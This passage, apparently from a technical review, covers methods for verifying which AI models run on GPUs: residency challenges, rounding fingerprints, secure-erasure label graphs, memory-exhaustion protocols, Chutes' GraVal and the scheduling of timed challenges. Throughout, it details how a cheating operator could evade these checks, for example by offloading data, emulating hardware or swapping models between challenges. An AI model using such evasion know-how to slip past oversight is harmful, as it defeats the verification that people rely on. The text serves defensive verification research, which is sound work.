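It could also be shorter than that. At 64 GB/s, the whole block needs 0.94 seconds to cross PCIe, so a gap not far above 350 ms is smaller than expected. Each challenge may have read only part of the block, or the GPU may have hashed the data while more was arriving, which would hide some of the transfer time. In the second case, an honest run took about 0.6 seconds, mostly spent on hashing, and about 38 GB can cross PCIe in that time. A prover with well-written software could then keep more than half the block in host memory and still answer on time. A faster hash would prevent this.

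If the prover keeps the block on a neighbouring GPU instead of in host memory, the 350 ms gap might shrink to about 50 ms, because NVLink is faster than PCIe.

A cheat could also leave the block in host memory and have the server's CPU hash it there, so that only the nonces and the digest have to be transferred. Monfared and colleagues argue that CPUs are inefficient at this work because it needs so much memory bandwidth. But *Open Sesame* (2016), a review of the competition that chose Argon2 as a password hash, describes Argon2 as optimised for x86 processors and deliberately ill-suited to GPUs. Each copy uses only 1 MiB of working memory, so much of the work can stay in the CPU's cache.

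A rough estimate suggests that the times could be close. One processor core hashes about 1 GB a second with BLAKE2b, so a server with a hundred cores would need about 0.6 seconds for a 60 GB block, plus the time for Argon2id. Before setting a deadline, a verifier should measure the fastest time the server's processor can achieve.

### Running language models beside the block

The team also ran language models on the H100 during the test. The largest, Qwen2.5-72B, has 72 billion parameters, which take up 36 GB even at 4 bits each, and the block leaves only 20 GB free. Part of the block therefore spilled into host memory, and the chip answered the challenges visibly more slowly than with the smaller models. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up 16 GB at 4 bits each and fits beside the block, so the test can't be expected to detect it.

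A determined cheat would instead keep the block in HBM and move part of the model out. Monfared and colleagues regard the considerable slowdown this causes as a built-in deterrent. The slowdown depends on the job. If 16 GB of the 72-billion-parameter model has to cross PCIe for every step, each step takes at least a quarter of a second, compared with 11 ms when all the weights are in HBM. A chatbot would then produce at most four tokens a second for each user. But in a bulk job with about 3,500 tokens in a batch, the H100's arithmetic takes as long as the transfer, so the cheat loses little speed by keeping those 16 GB outside HBM.

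The team's other probes measure how busy the chip is. On a T4, an older and much smaller GPU, the proof-of-work puzzle took 19 seconds on average when the GPU was otherwise idle. It took 33 seconds with TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, running at the same time, and 52 seconds with Qwen2.5-7B. Even with Qwen2.5-7B running, about 31% of puzzles should finish within the idle GPU's average time. The team suggests timing at least 20 puzzles, which takes more than six minutes on an idle T4.

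On the H100, larger models slowed the matrix probe down more. Its matrices have 32,768 rows and columns, so repeating the multiplication would be expensive for the verifier. To check a claimed product C of two matrices A and B, the verifier instead picks a random vector r of zeros and ones and compares

A × (B × r) with C × r

This takes only a few multiplications of a matrix by a vector. A wrong product passes each round with a probability of at most one half, so it passes all five rounds the team used with a probability of at most 1 in 32. With ordinary GPU arithmetic, the verifier also has to allow for rounding, since even a correctly computed product won't match exactly.

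These probes have to run continuously, and over ten-minute trials they raised the GPU's power consumption. The proof-of-work and sequential probes also noticeably slowed the language models running alongside them. The residency test had a negligible effect on both power and speed because it ran only about ten times in ten minutes. But it needs a reserved block of memory, and on an H100 a 60 GB block takes up three quarters of the space the operator could otherwise use for weights and conversations.

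An operator may also object because response times change with whatever else the GPU is doing, so they can reveal something about its workload to the verifier. The team suggests hiding this with random delays or padding. This is awkward for a timed check, since the verifier would have to extend the deadline by the same amount.

### Identifying the type of GPU

To guard against outsourcing, Monfared and colleagues add a test that identifies the GPU model from its rounding errors. The GPU runs a fixed series of matrix calculations, arranged in several ways so that NVIDIA's software libraries use different routines, each with its own small rounding errors. The pattern of errors is the same on every GPU of one model but differs between GPU models.

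The GPU hashes this pattern into a short key and uses the key to mask the entire reserved block before answering. A different type of GPU would get a different key, so its digest would be wrong, but an identical GPU would still pass.

If every chip has different random data, the operator gains little by passing the work to an identical GPU, unless the verifier doesn't know about that GPU. A GPU with 80 GB of memory can hold only one 60 GB block, so the operator frees 60 GB on one GPU by using up 60 GB on another.

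The fingerprint has a more basic weakness if its input never changes, because the key is then the same for every GPU of that model running the same software. Anyone with access to one H100 can compute the key once and copy it to a different kind of machine. Monfared and colleagues themselves call the scheme "not a secure binding". The verifier could derive the input from the nonce, which would force the prover to repeat the calculation for every challenge.

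Even that may not require the right hardware. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, reproduced the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs exactly in software alone. A cheat could do the same on another machine, although emulation is slower and might miss the deadline.

Rounding also doesn't separate all GPU types equally well. In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024) tried to identify GPUs from the outputs of AI models running on them, and were between 83.9% and 100% accurate when they had full access to the model. An honest operator can also fail the test. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* lists software versions, custom routines and batch size among the things that affect rounding. A routine update to NVIDIA's libraries could therefore change the key, so the verifier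 and operator would have to agree on exact versions.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* measures how long each of a GPU's processing units takes to reach each region of the GPU's memory. These timings form a fingerprint that might distinguish individual chips, if the operator can't fake it.

### How large the block has to be

Suppose the verifier wants to allow one approved model on a chip and leave no room for a second. It has to challenge the approved weights too, or the prover could simply replace them with another model of the same size. The block must then satisfy

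block > chip memory − approved model − second model

On an 80 GB H100 that serves Llama 2 70B at 4 bits, the approved model takes 35 GB. The reserved block must be larger than 80 − 35 − 35 = 10 GB to keep out a second model of the same size. The smallest such block leaves the operator just under 35 GB for the key-value cache and the chip's programs.

The block has to grow as the second model gets smaller. The last column of the table gives the number of full-length conversations that still fit, ignoring the memory that programs need. Llama 2 70B needs about 1.3 GB of cache for a conversation of 4,096 tokens, its maximum.

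| Second model to keep out | Its size | Block must exceed | Conversations that still fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters at 4 bits | 35 GB | 10 GB | 26 |
| 32 billion parameters at 4 bits | 16 GB | 29 GB | 11 |
| 8 billion parameters at 4 bits | 4 GB | 41 GB | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B at 8 bits | 0.9 GB | 44.1 GB | 0 |

The operator could hide a model in any memory available for conversations. A reserved block can therefore rule out a second large model and still leave enough memory for conversations, but it can't rule out a small one while the chip is serving users.

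A real verifier would have to add to the minimum figures in the table. Compression at the high end of the range that Tan and colleagues found would shrink the approved weights from 35 GB to 27 GB, and the prover can also fetch 3.2 GB over PCIe within a 50 ms deadline. To keep out the second 70-billion-parameter model, the block therefore has to be about 21 GB instead of 10 GB. If the prover can fetch from a neighbouring GPU over NVLink, it can get 22.5 GB instead of 3.2 GB. The block then has to be about 41 GB, which leaves the operator about 4 GB.

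The reserved block has to be larger when chips can share a model. Suppose eight H100s in one server each serve their own copy of Llama 2 70B. A hidden 35 GB model split over all eight needs only 4.4 GB on each, so every chip needs a block of nearly 41 GB, before any allowance for compression or fetching. In general, the group's total spare memory has to be smaller than the hidden model.

For large groups of chips, the limit becomes very tight. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, considers 100 chips with 192 GB each and a hidden model of 1 GB. The verifier has to account for all but 0.005% of the memory, which leaves about 10 MB per chip. The L2 cache of an H100 alone holds 50 MB. No chip could serve users with so little free memory, so the post proposes the check as part of a periodic memory wipe, after which the operator reloads the approved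 model.

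## Filling the remaining memory so that no second model fits

A verifier can rule out a hidden model without knowing anything about it by using a proof of secure erasure. The verifier makes the prover fill every free byte with incompressible data, then asks for the contents of random positions, with a short deadline for each answer. A prover who keeps 20 GB of other data in a 140 GB memory is missing one seventh of the required data, and twenty questions expose this 95% of the time. Monfared and colleagues used a partial version on an H100, reserving a 60 GB block and leaving 20 GB for ordinary work.

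A complete fill leaves no room for users' conversations, so the operator has to take the machine out of service during the check. The approved model can stay in memory if the verifier also challenges it and counts it at its compressed size. Wiping everything and reloading the approved model is simpler, because the verifier doesn't need the weights to check the wipe.

The filling also has to cover host memory and any drives in the machine, because a model hidden on a drive would survive a wipe of the GPU and could be back in HBM within seconds. As samdorey points out, all the memory has to be full at the same time. If the verifier checks drives one at a time, the prover can copy the hidden model to a drive that isn't being checked.

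### Sending the filling or generating it on the machine

*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) traces these protocols to a 2010 design by Perito and Tsudik for small embedded devices. In that design, the verifier sends enough random data to fill the device's memory, and the device returns a keyed hash of that data. The last part of the data is the key, so the device can't hash the data as it arrives and discard what it has already hashed.

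If the random numbers are sent to the prover, it cannot recompute any it has deleted, so the deadline only has to stop it from fetching them from somewhere else. The drawback is the amount of data to send. Samdorey puts the total memory of a rack, including drives, at 500 TB, which would take two to three hours to send over a 400-gigabit link.

Sending the random numbers looks much more practical without the drives. A rack of NVIDIA's GB200 system, with 72 GPUs and 36 processors, has about 30 TB of HBM and processor memory, which the same link could fill in about ten minutes. But the verifier needs a source of random numbers and a fast link for each rack it fills simultaneously. With a single link, filling 1,000 racks would take a week, and the first would have to stay full until the last was done.

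The verifier can instead send a short seed and have the machine generate the filling itself. This removes the network bottleneck but lets a cheat keep only the seed and recompute whatever the verifier asks for. If each block is the hash of the seed and the block's position, the cheat could answer sooner than an honest prover. The server processor in samdorey's tests computed 40.9 million hashes a second, or one every 24 nanoseconds, while an H100 takes 353 nanoseconds to read an item from its HBM.

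Chaining the blocks, so that each is the hash of the one before, doesn't help much. The cheat can still free 99.9% of the memory by storing only every thousandth block and rebuilding any other with at most 999 hashes, which takes 24 microseconds.

The verifier could instead make every block slow to compute, for example by requiring 65,536 successive hashes for each one. That would stop the cheat, but the honest prover would also have to do 65,536 hashes for every 32 bytes of memory. Researchers therefore looked for a way to share most of the work among the blocks without letting a prover who deletes some of them recompute them quickly.

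### The label graph

Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs proposed using a graph in 2011. Their method's running time grows with the square of the memory size, according to Gil-Pons and colleagues. A memory of 130 GiB holds 4.4 billion 32-byte blocks, so the method would need about 19 billion billion hashes, which would take some 15,000 years at the speed above. In 2014, Karvelas and Kiayias found a graph that takes much less time to compute, but they could prove only that it erases at least 1/32 of the memory, or 2.5 GB on an 80 GB chip.

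Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, designed a graph that is both reasonably fast and able to fill nearly all of the memory. A graph here is a set of numbered nodes joined by one-way arrows that never form a loop. The nodes with arrows into a given node are its parents. The protocol works as follows:

1. The verifier sends a fresh random seed, which determines the hash function H for this session.
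2. The prover computes a label for each node by hashing the node's number together with its parents' labels. If node 7 has parents 3 and 5, then L(7) = H(7 ‖ L(3) ‖ L(5)), where ‖ means joining the data end to end. A node without parents has the label L(n) = H(n).
3. The prover keeps only the labels that are costly to recompute. The rest are scaffolding, which it overwrites as it goes.
4. When the kept labels fill the memory, the verifier asks for one at random, times the answer and compares it with the correct label. It repeats this for many rounds.

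The graph's shape determines which labels are hard to recompute. Bursuc and colleagues start from a single node and repeatedly double the graph by joining two copies of it through connectors, which are meshes of nodes with many separate paths from one side to the other. Storing one label in a connector blocks only one of these paths, so a cheating prover cannot cut off the second copy from the first by storing a few well-chosen labels. At the end, the prover keeps only labels from the second copy in the last doubling.

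The prover can also compute the labels in place, using almost no memory beyond what the kept labels will occupy. This matters because any workspace the program still needs can't be filled.

This is secure because the graph is depth-robust. Suppose an honest prover stores μ labels and a cheat stores only s, chosen from anywhere in the graph, including the scaffolding. In a depth-robust graph, at least μ − s of the labels the verifier may ask for are each at the end of an unbroken chain of at least γ missing labels. To produce any one of those μ − s labels, the cheat has to compute at least γ hashes one after another.

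### Fewer hashes than a missing label needs

Let q be the number of hashes a cheat can compute between receiving a challenge and the deadline:

q = hashes per second × deadline in seconds

The protocol is secure if

q < γ

The cheat then runs out of time whenever the verifier asks for one of the costly missing labels. Its chance of surviving r rounds is at most about

(s ÷ μ)^r

Bursuc and colleagues give the example of malware that takes up 6 KB of a device's 100 KB of memory, leaving room for 94% of the labels. After 112 rounds, its chance of escaping detection is below one in a thousand. A cheat who keeps Qwen3.5-0.8B (0.9 GB) in a 130 GiB memory can store more than 99% of the labels, so the verifier needs about 1,070 rounds for the same confidence. At one millisecond per round, that would take only about a second.

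The verifier asks for one label per round instead of a hash of the whole memory because computing the hash would give a cheating prover time to rebuild missing data. An honest prover only has to look up the label, so the deadline can be short.

The proof is a compression argument. If a cheat could reliably answer for more labels than it had room to store, one could use its program to write down a random function in less space than the function's information requires. This is possible only with negligible probability.

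This tight bound applies only to cheats who never guess and who only compute hashes that correspond to real labels in the graph. For other cheats, the proof is weaker because it counts each label as log₂(m) + log₂(q) bits shorter, where m is the total number of labels kept. For 130 GiB and the value of q in the tests below, this removes 47 of each label's 256 bits. The proof then can't rule out a cheat who frees about 18% of the memory, or 24 GiB, enough for a 50-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, though that doesn't mean anyone knows how to do it. Bursuc and colleagues consider the restricted cheat plausible and say that closing the gap needs further work. Longer labels would narrow it.

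Earlier protocols required cutting the device off from all outside help, with a metal enclosure or radio jamming if necessary. Bursuc and colleagues allow an accomplice who has unlimited computing power and can rearrange the device's memory between rounds, as long as the accomplice is too far away to help during a round. That condition suits a sensor whose attacker is across town, but a GPU's likely helper is in the same rack, a microsecond away.

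Gil-Pons and colleagues ran seven erasure protocols on three microcontrollers with between 138 and 440 KB of memory. All seven were feasible, although slow devices took several seconds. No protocol was best under all conditions, and network speed and fixed overheads hidden in the protocols mattered more than expected from theory. A GPU server has millions of times as much memory as these devices, so the rate at which the work grows with memory size matters much more there.

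### Amodo Design's tests

Amodo Design, an engineering company that works on checking AI agreements, tried the label graph on larger machines in 2026, as samdorey reports. It started with a small hobby computer, a Raspberry Pi 5 with 2 GB of memory. The program wiped more than 1,900 MB of that memory, along with an attached solid-state drive.

Much of the difficulty was getting access to the physical memory. An operating system normally gives each program virtual addresses and may quietly move some of its data to a drive when space runs short. An honest prover could then miss the deadline because its labels were no longer in memory. Amodo therefore built its eraser into the core of a stripped-down Linux system. Mistakes about which memory was safe to overwrite crashed the machine or made Linux shut the eraser down.

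The team then moved to a server with NVIDIA H200 GPUs and a 32-core AMD processor. After testing several hash functions on short inputs, it chose BLAKE3 for the GPU's memory because BLAKE3 suits the GPU's many parallel units. For host memory and drives, it chose a function built from the AES cipher, since processors have special circuits for AES. Using different functions also makes it harder for the GPU and the processor to recompute each other's labels.

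The AES function is not a cryptographic hash. Samdorey argues that the function only has to make it impossible to get a label without doing the calculation. But the usual security guarantee for such a function assumes a secret key, and here the prover must know the key to compute the labels. The proof by Bursuc and colleagues assumes an ideal random function, so it doesn't directly cover the AES function.

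The calculation first treated the memory as one large graph. Filling 130 GiB takes about 4.4 billion kept labels, but the scaffolding brought the total to 9.1 trillion hashes, nearly 2,084 per kept label. At 40.9 million hashes a second, this takes 61 hours.

These figures correct Amodo's original post, which left out part of the requirement to keep only labels that are hard to recompute, and so missed a key factor in the wipe time. The omitted part is what makes the scheme secure. A machine filled with labels that are easy to recompute would look just as full and answer honest challenges just as well, so a test in which nobody tried to cheat would not have revealed the mistake.

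One large graph gives far more protection than the deadline requires. Its chains are billions of hashes long, while a cheat can compute only a few tens of thousands in a round. Amodo assumed a round trip of 1 millisecond, which gives

q = 40.9 million × 0.001 = 40,900

In this construction γ must be a power of two, so the smallest safe value is 65,536. The team therefore split the memory into chunks and gave each its own graph with γ = 65,536, or 32,768 for the chunks in GPU memory. Bursuc and colleagues had proved that separate graphs remain depth-robust when combined this way.

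Splitting reduces the scaffolding. According to a formula by Bursuc and colleagues, a graph that keeps 2^k labels requires about 2(k² + k + 3) hashes per label. This is 2,118 for k = 32, close to Amodo's figure for the single graph, but only 550 for k = 16. Splitting therefore cuts the time from 61 hours to about 16, and different cores can work on different chunks. The rate of 40.9 million hashes a second appears to be for one core. If so, 32 cores would finish in about half an hour.

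Amodo scaled its results up to a GB200 compute tray, which holds four GPUs and two processors, and estimated that filling the tray's memory would take 2,565 seconds, or about 43 minutes. All the trays in a rack can work at the same time. The team had not tested this hardware, and the estimate excludes the drives.

The margin between 40,900 and 65,536 is only a factor of 1.6, so a cheat whose chip computes the AES function twice as fast would have time to rebuild a missing label. The verifier can prevent this by doubling γ to 131,072, which by the same formula adds only about 12% to the hashing. Shortening the deadline to 10 microseconds would reduce the work, because a γ of 512 would then be enough and the prover would need only 186 hashes per label.

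Adding cores doesn't help a cheat compute a single chain faster. But the proof limits the total number of hashes in a round, and 32 cores could together make about 1.3 million in a millisecond. Someone would have to extend the proof before it covered Amodo's settings.

A deadline of 1 millisecond also gives a helper anywhere in the data centre ample time to send the missing labels. The verifier therefore has to either fill all the connected machines at once and cut them off from everything else, or measure delays of about a microsecond.

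Samdorey had not yet reported timings for the challenge phase, but expects the verifier's own calculations to be the slowest part. To know one label in a chunk, the verifier has to compute that chunk's graph, which takes about 36 million hashes, or 0.9 seconds on one core. The 1,070 rounds needed to catch a 0.9 GB model would take about 16 minutes of computation on one core. The verifier can do this while the prover fills its memory, or beforehand.

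### Drives and other places a wipe can miss

Including the drives lengthens a wipe from less than an hour to about a day. Amodo filled a 1 TB drive advertised at 4,000 MB/s. The drive wrote at that speed for about 12 GiB, until its fast cache was full, and then slowed to between 70 and 180 MiB/s. Filling the whole drive took about 1 hour and 35 minutes, so at the same rate the 15 TB in a GB200 tray would take more than 24 hours.

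That figure depends heavily on the hardware. If the drives could sustain 4,000 MB/s, writing 15 TB would take just over an hour, and writing to several drives in parallel would reduce the time further. Amodo plans to test parallel writing. It is also considering data centres that keep storage outside the compute trays, where wiping a tray would not involve a drive.

Even a successful wipe leaves some memory untouched, because the machine still needs its operating system, its GPU drivers, and the program that computes the labels and answers the challenges. Samdorey expects a minimal Linux system to bring this below 1 GiB. That is still enough to hold Qwen3.5-0.8B, although an honest machine uses some of it for the eraser. A 72-GPU rack has 18 trays, and 1 GiB in each could together hold a 38-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. The model doesn't have to run during the wipe, so the prover can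 keep a piece of it in each tray and reassemble it once the machines are connected again.

Solid-state drives have more room for hidden data, because each contains more flash memory than its advertised capacity, commonly at least 7% more. The drive uses this spare flash to replace worn-out cells and move data around. The server normally cannot address it, but a prover who rewrites the drive's internal software might be able to store data there. On 15 TB of drives, 7% is about 1 TB, the size of a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* lists evasion through flash that cannot be erased among its open questions.

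Network switches and other equipment in the data centre also have memory, and Amodo has not yet worked out how to wipe it. A prover that has secretly installed more memory than it declared can also fill the declared part honestly and keep the second model in the rest.

### Keeping the memory full for hours

A proof of secure erasure covers the memory at only one moment. A memory-exhaustion protocol, an idea from late 2025, is meant to keep the memory full throughout an inspection period so that the prover never has room for forbidden work. The verifier should have at least a 99% chance of catching any computation that needs more than a small amount of free space, and should never accuse an honest prover. The protocol may at most double the memory or time that the allowed work requires, not counting a fixed start-up overhead.

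The easiest case is a machine that is supposed to be idle. The verifier fills 99% of the machine's memory with random bits at the start and asks for all of them back at the end. If the machine can't store the bits elsewhere, it can use only the remaining 1% in the meantime, apart from the limited possibilities of catalytic computation, which temporarily changes the stored bits and then restores them.

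Sending so much data twice is slow, so a second version uses short messages and a deadline:

1. The verifier sends a 100-bit seed. The prover expands it into filling for 99% of its memory, using a function that is deliberately slow to compute.
2. The verifier sends another 100-bit number. The prover quickly expands this into a mask as long as the filling.
3. The prover counts the positions where the mask and the filling both contain a 1, and returns a single bit that tells whether the count is odd or even.
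4. The verifier repeats steps 2 and 3 with a new number each time, as often as the connection allows. It reports the prover for a wrong answer, or for one that takes more than twice the honest time.

If a substantial part of the filling is missing, each answer is little better than a coin toss, so a cheat has only about a one-in-a-million chance of answering twenty challenges in a row correctly. The challenges are meant to come so quickly that the machine has no time for anything else, so the method is unsuitable for a machine in service. Even on an idle machine, the challenge has to be tuned to take up all the available time.

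A real server also has drives and an ordinary processor, so the prover can cheat by moving part of the filling to a drive and fetching it for each challenge, or by having the processor do part of the counting. Drives may be too slow for the first method if the challenge is quick. With SHA-256, however, an H100 would need roughly 0.4 seconds to generate a mask for 80 GB. A deadline of twice that would let the prover fetch 11 GB from one drive and 51 GB from host memory, so the challenge would need a much faster mask function.

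Stopping the processor from helping is harder, because counting bits is simple work that makes little use of a GPU's strengths. A challenge based on multiplying matrices would favour the GPU much more, but nobody has worked out the details or shown that either version is secure on an H100. The protocol also doesn't yet deal with several GPUs helping one another.

The proposal is far more ambitious for a machine that is running an approved computation. Its memory then holds useful data, which the prover might compress to make room. To prevent this, the verifier would scramble the memory with a secret permutation so that it looks like random noise to the prover. The verifier would also supply a program that unscrambles a small part, carries out one step of the approved computation and scrambles the result again. At the end, the prover would return the memory's contents, and the verifier would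 check the result, perhaps with a short cryptographic proof.

The prover has to run this program without being able to extract the secret permutation from it. Hiding a program's workings in this way is called obfuscation, and cryptographers have proved that its strongest form is impossible for programs in general. A weaker form exists and may be sufficient, but it would slow the computation enormously. A version restricted to matrix multiplications and the other simple operations in AI models might require less computation, but no one has designed it. The security of the scheme is also a conjecture, supported only by a rough argument.

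The definition of success is still unsettled. The current one would count a prover as cheating if it learned an approved model's intermediate results on the way to the final output, even though this seems harmless. Simpler methods, such as having technicians from both sides set up each server together, may also give the same assurance.

### Chutes' capacity test

Chutes, a commercial network, has used a much simpler test of free memory. It pays independent operators, called miners, to run AI models on their GPUs. The miners are anonymous, so one could claim to have a more expensive GPU than it does. Chutes checks for this with a program called GraVal, which makes the GPU do matrix multiplications derived from the GPU's device information. The test requires 95% of the GPU's total memory to be available for the matrices.

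The GPU does the multiplications one after another and returns only diagonal slices of the matrices, to limit the data it sends. Chutes describes the combination of timing and memory access pattern as a signature of the GPU's speed and memory size. The test also produces an encryption key tied to that GPU, which protects later traffic to it.

GraVal runs when a miner adds a GPU and again whenever an application starts on one. A pass is evidence that little else was in memory at that moment. On an 80 GB GPU, the 5% that the test leaves unfilled is 4 GB, enough for an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter. The test has to finish before the approved model is loaded, so the miner could load something else alongside that model afterwards. Chutes keeps the source code private and gives no error rates, so outsiders can't judge how well the test would withstand a determined cheat.

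Chutes can detect a miner who switches models later by asking for a hash of the model's files, starting at a random position. Chutes says this defeats switching, but the files can be intact on a drive while a different model is in GPU memory. A separate component ties each output token to a particular version of a model, which is closer to what customers want to know.

According to Agar, in *Please excuse our absence from Proof of Talk in Paris*, Chutes has since moved its platform and all active applications to hardware enclaves, and its validator, the central service that checks miners, no longer needs its own GPUs. Before an application starts, the validator now checks signed reports from the Intel processor and the NVIDIA GPU. The processor's report covers the software the machine has booted, and the machine's main drive stays locked unless the check succeeds.

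This also gives Chutes' customers privacy, since a miner should no longer be able to read their data in memory. But the checks now depend on Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware and keys, and Chutes warns in its documentation that enclaves have had vulnerabilities and will probably have more.

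## Setting the deadline and the interval between challenges

A verifier has to choose three lengths of time. The deadline is how long the prover has to answer one challenge. The challenge interval is the time from one challenge to the next, when the prover could have something else in memory. The calibration period is how long the verifier can keep using a deadline before measuring again, since faster chips and better software make an old deadline too generous. The verifier has to get all three right, because even a perfect deadline is of little use if the prover has a predictable hour between challenges.

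### The gap the deadline has to fit into

A usable deadline satisfies

slowest honest answer < deadline < fastest dishonest answer

An H100 can read a 70 GB shard from its own HBM in 21 ms, while copying the shard from a neighbouring GPU takes at least 156 ms. That looks like a gap of 135 ms, but both figures are best cases. The verifier has to compare the honest prover on a bad day with the dishonest prover on a good one. The gap survives only if

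f > v + b + s

Here f is the extra time a cheat needs to fetch the data, v is the difference between the longest and shortest network delays, b is the longest delay that other work on an honest chip can cause, and s is the time a cheat can save by running faster code than the honest prover.

If network delays vary by 30 ms, the gap shrinks to 105 ms. If the chip must also finish a batch of 1,500 tokens before starting the challenge, at about 70 microseconds per token, the wait uses up the remaining 105 ms and no deadline works. A dishonest prover can avoid this wait by dropping all other work when a challenge arrives. Honest operators can shorten it by processing long prompts in smaller pieces. A piece of 200 tokens delays the challenge by only 14 ms.

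Sharing memory bandwidth also delays the answer. If the running model keeps using half the HBM bandwidth during the challenge, the honest read takes 42 ms instead of 21. Cloud companies sometimes divide one GPU among several customers and may not want to pause those customers' work. Monfared and colleagues list shared use, scheduling and the fair division of bandwidth as constraints that a continuous version of their test would have to handle.

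Kovah, Kallenberg and colleagues, in *New Results for Timing-Based Attestation*, measured how much response times vary on ordinary machines. They ran a check similar to Pioneer on 31 identical office PCs, up to ten network links away from the verifier. An honest answer took about 111 ms, and their test attack added about 1.9 ms (1.7%). An early version of their software made the PC's other processor cores wait during the check, which added as much as 16 ms of random delay, about eight times the delay from the attack. After they fixed this, they could tell the attack from an honest answer.

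Answers that crossed three routers also took longer than answers that crossed one or none, so Kovah and colleagues proposed basing the upper time limit on the farthest point on the network. This protects distant PCs from false alarms but gives nearby ones some time to spare.

Designers of timed checks often set the deadline at the longest known network round trip. Steiner and Lupu (2019), in *Towards More Practical Software-based Attestation*, point out that some honest devices on real wireless networks still miss it. A later deadline requires a longer check, so that an attack still causes a noticeable delay, and a longer check keeps the device from its normal work. Their alternative treats the delay statistically. In tests over uncontrolled Wi-Fi, it recognised 8% more of the honest devices than the best existing method, accepted no dishonest ones, and cut the time and energy honest devices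 used by a factor of about seven.

A longer deadline in a memory challenge lets the prover hide more data. Allowing 30 ms for the network, for example, lets it keep another 13.5 GB on a neighbouring GPU. Moving the verifier's timer closer to the chips is therefore better than extending the deadline.

### False alarms in a large fleet

Even a very low error rate produces many false alarms when there are many chips to check. If a verifier challenges each of 100,000 chips once a minute on average, it sends 144 million challenges a day. If honest chips fail one challenge in a million, the verifier gets 144 false alarms a day. At the 0.5% rate that *SAGE* accepted for a single GPU, it would get 720,000 a day.

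The one-in-a-million rate is also hard to verify. *SAGE* set its threshold from 100 runs by assuming that the times followed a normal distribution, or bell curve. Real machines tend to have more long delays than that curve predicts. Kovah and colleagues set their limits three standard deviations either side of the average. A normal distribution would put about one answer in 370 outside those limits, but one PC had 4 of its 190 answers outside its own limits, and another had 9 of 190 outside the limits set on a supposedly identical machine.

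To show with 95% confidence that honest failures are rarer than one in a million, a verifier needs about three million honest challenges without a single failure. That would take nearly six years on one chip at one challenge a minute. A fleet of 100,000 chips could do it in half an hour, but a test that short covers only one set of conditions, so the verifier would learn little about failures when the network is busy or the chips are hot.

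Failures also come in clusters. A faulty switch can delay all 72 chips in a rack at once and set off 72 alarms. The verifier can't ignore clusters, because a prover who takes over a whole rack for a hidden job would produce the same pattern.

### Asking again, counting and averaging

The obvious response to a late answer is to send another challenge, and to raise an alarm only after several failures in a row. If honest chips fail 0.5% of challenges independently, the chance of four failures in a row is about 6 in 10 billion, which would mean one false alarm every 11 days across the whole fleet. Kovah and colleagues used a rule of this kind, and the longest run of failures they saw on an honest PC was two.

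Their rule of waiting for consecutive misses works because the malware they were looking for stays in place between checks. But a prover hiding a model can load the approved weights as soon as it misses a challenge and pass the retry a few seconds later, so a verifier using this rule would rarely catch it.

The verifier does better by recording every miss and counting over a longer period. At one challenge a minute, a chip faces 43,200 challenges a month. If an honest chip misses one challenge in a million, about 1.3 chips in a fleet of 100,000 would have three or more misses in a given month, and a chip with four or more would turn up about once every six years. But if the verifier acts only after four misses, the prover can miss three challenges per chip every month without triggering a response.

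Watching the fleet's total as well makes those free misses much less useful. An honest fleet would have 144 misses a day, give or take about 12, so 200 in one day would be very unlikely by chance. This assumes that failures are independent, and a single bad switch could easily cause the extra misses.

Averaging helps when each answer is only slightly late. In one of their methods, Monfared and colleagues subtract a fixed allowance for the network from each response time, average the results and compare the average with a limit. Averaging n answers reduces random noise by a factor of √n. If single answers vary with a standard deviation of σ and cheating adds a delay of δ, the number of answers needed is

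n ≈ 50 × (σ ÷ δ)²

for a false-alarm rate of one in a million and a 99% chance of detection. If the delay is as large as the noise, the verifier needs 50 answers, which takes 50 minutes at one a minute. If it is a tenth as large, the verifier needs 5,000 answers and has to wait three and a half days.

Averaging also works only if the prover cheats on every answer. If the prover is late only once in 100 challenges, even a 350 ms delay raises the average by just 3.5 ms. Averaging is therefore suited to detecting a permanent arrangement, such as keeping part of a reserved block in host memory. To catch occasional model swaps, the verifier has to look at individual late answers.

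### Choosing when to challenge

Between challenges, a prover can remove the approved model, run another one, and put the approved model back. Suppose all three steps together take 30 seconds. The prover sees every challenge arrive, so it can begin immediately after one.

If challenges come exactly once a minute, the verifier never catches it. If each interval is a random length between 0 and 120 seconds, with every length equally likely, the verifier catches it with probability

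P = 30 ÷ 120 = 25%

With exponential intervals, a challenge is equally likely to come in any given second, however long it has been since the last one. If the average interval is again 60 seconds, then

P = 1 − e^(−30/60) = 39%

The table compares the two schedules for absences of different lengths, each starting just after a challenge. The last two columns give the chance that the verifier fails to detect any of ten such absences.

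| Length of each absence | Detection, uniform | Detection, exponential | Ten unnoticed, uniform | Ten unnoticed, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 2.5% | 4.9% | 78% | 61% |
| 10 s | 8% | 15% | 42% | 19% |
| 30 s | 25% | 39% | 6% | 0.7% |
| 60 s | 50% | 63% | 0.1% | below 0.01% |
| 120 s | 100% | 86% | 0% | below 0.01% |

Monfared and colleagues chose uniform intervals for their residency test because these leave no long gaps, and saw no practical advantage in exponential ones. Uniform intervals guarantee a challenge within two minutes, while 14% of exponential intervals are longer than that. Uniform intervals are also better at catching absences that start at a random moment. They catch 44% of such absences when these last 30 seconds, compared with 39% for exponential intervals.

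But a prover who is hiding something wouldn't start an absence at a random moment. Under the uniform schedule, the chance of a challenge in the next second is 1 in 120 just after the last one, and it rises until a challenge is certain. The prover can therefore leave right after a challenge and come back before the risk grows. Under the exponential schedule, no moment is safer than another. It is better at catching well-timed absences of up to about 96 seconds, which matters more now that good software can swap models in a few seconds.

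A verifier can get most of both advantages by using exponentially distributed intervals but always sending a challenge if three minutes have passed without one. This adds only about 5% to the number of challenges.

Exponential intervals also keep the prover from gaining by splitting up its absences. Five minutes of absence go unnoticed 0.7% of the time, whether the prover takes them all at once or in a hundred pieces. Under the uniform schedule, the verifier is certain to catch a single five-minute absence. But if the prover splits the five minutes into ten absences of 30 seconds, the verifier misses all of them 6% of the time, and with a hundred absences of 3 seconds, this rises to 8%.

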